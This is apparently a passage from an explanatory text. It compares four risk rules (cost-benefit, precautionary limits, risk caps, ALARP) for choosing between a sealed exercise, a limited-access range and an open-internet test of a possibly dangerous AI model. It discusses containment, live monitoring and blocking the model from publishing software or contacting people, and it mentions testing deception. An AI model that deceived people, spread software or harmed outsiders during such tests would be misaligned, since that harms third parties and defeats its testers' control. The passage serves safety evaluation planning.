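| Rule | Sealed exercise | Range with limited access | Test on the open internet |
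|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | Worth running if limited access is not possible | Best choice | Rejected, because it adds 28 in harm for 9 in value |
| Precautionary limit | Allowed after a check of the isolation | Allowed only if the model cannot publish software or contact people | Rejected |
| Risk caps | Allowed | Allowed with live monitoring and the consent of the approved sites | Rejected, because it has a 30% chance of harming someone |
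| ALARP | Allowed with any other reasonable precautions | Allowed with live monitoring | Rejected, because limited access avoids much more harm than it costs |

Monitoring lowers the limited version's total risk to 0.5%, which is within the first cap. But each of the ten sites still has a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm, so the second cap requires their consent, and a site that consents is no longer an outsider.

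The four rules therefore give the same result for the sealed exercise and the open-internet test, and differ mainly in the conditions they set for limited access. To meet all four, testers would need to stop the model from posting or uploading anything, monitor it live and ask the approved sites for permission. A test of deception would then need simulated people.

Open access fails every rule partly because of the numbers used. If better containment cut the chance of harming an outsider to 8%, open access would pass the cost-benefit test, because it would add 9 in value and 6 in harm, but it would still break the cap on total risk. If the chance fell to 0.5%, open access would meet that cap too, but the precautionary rule would still forbid it if the model could publish software that spreads.

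Precautions that take little effort and leave the model's task unchanged, such as checking the connection before each run, are also justified under all of the rules. Under any of them, a regulator could start with the sealed version and stop there if it showed that the model needed heavy safeguards.
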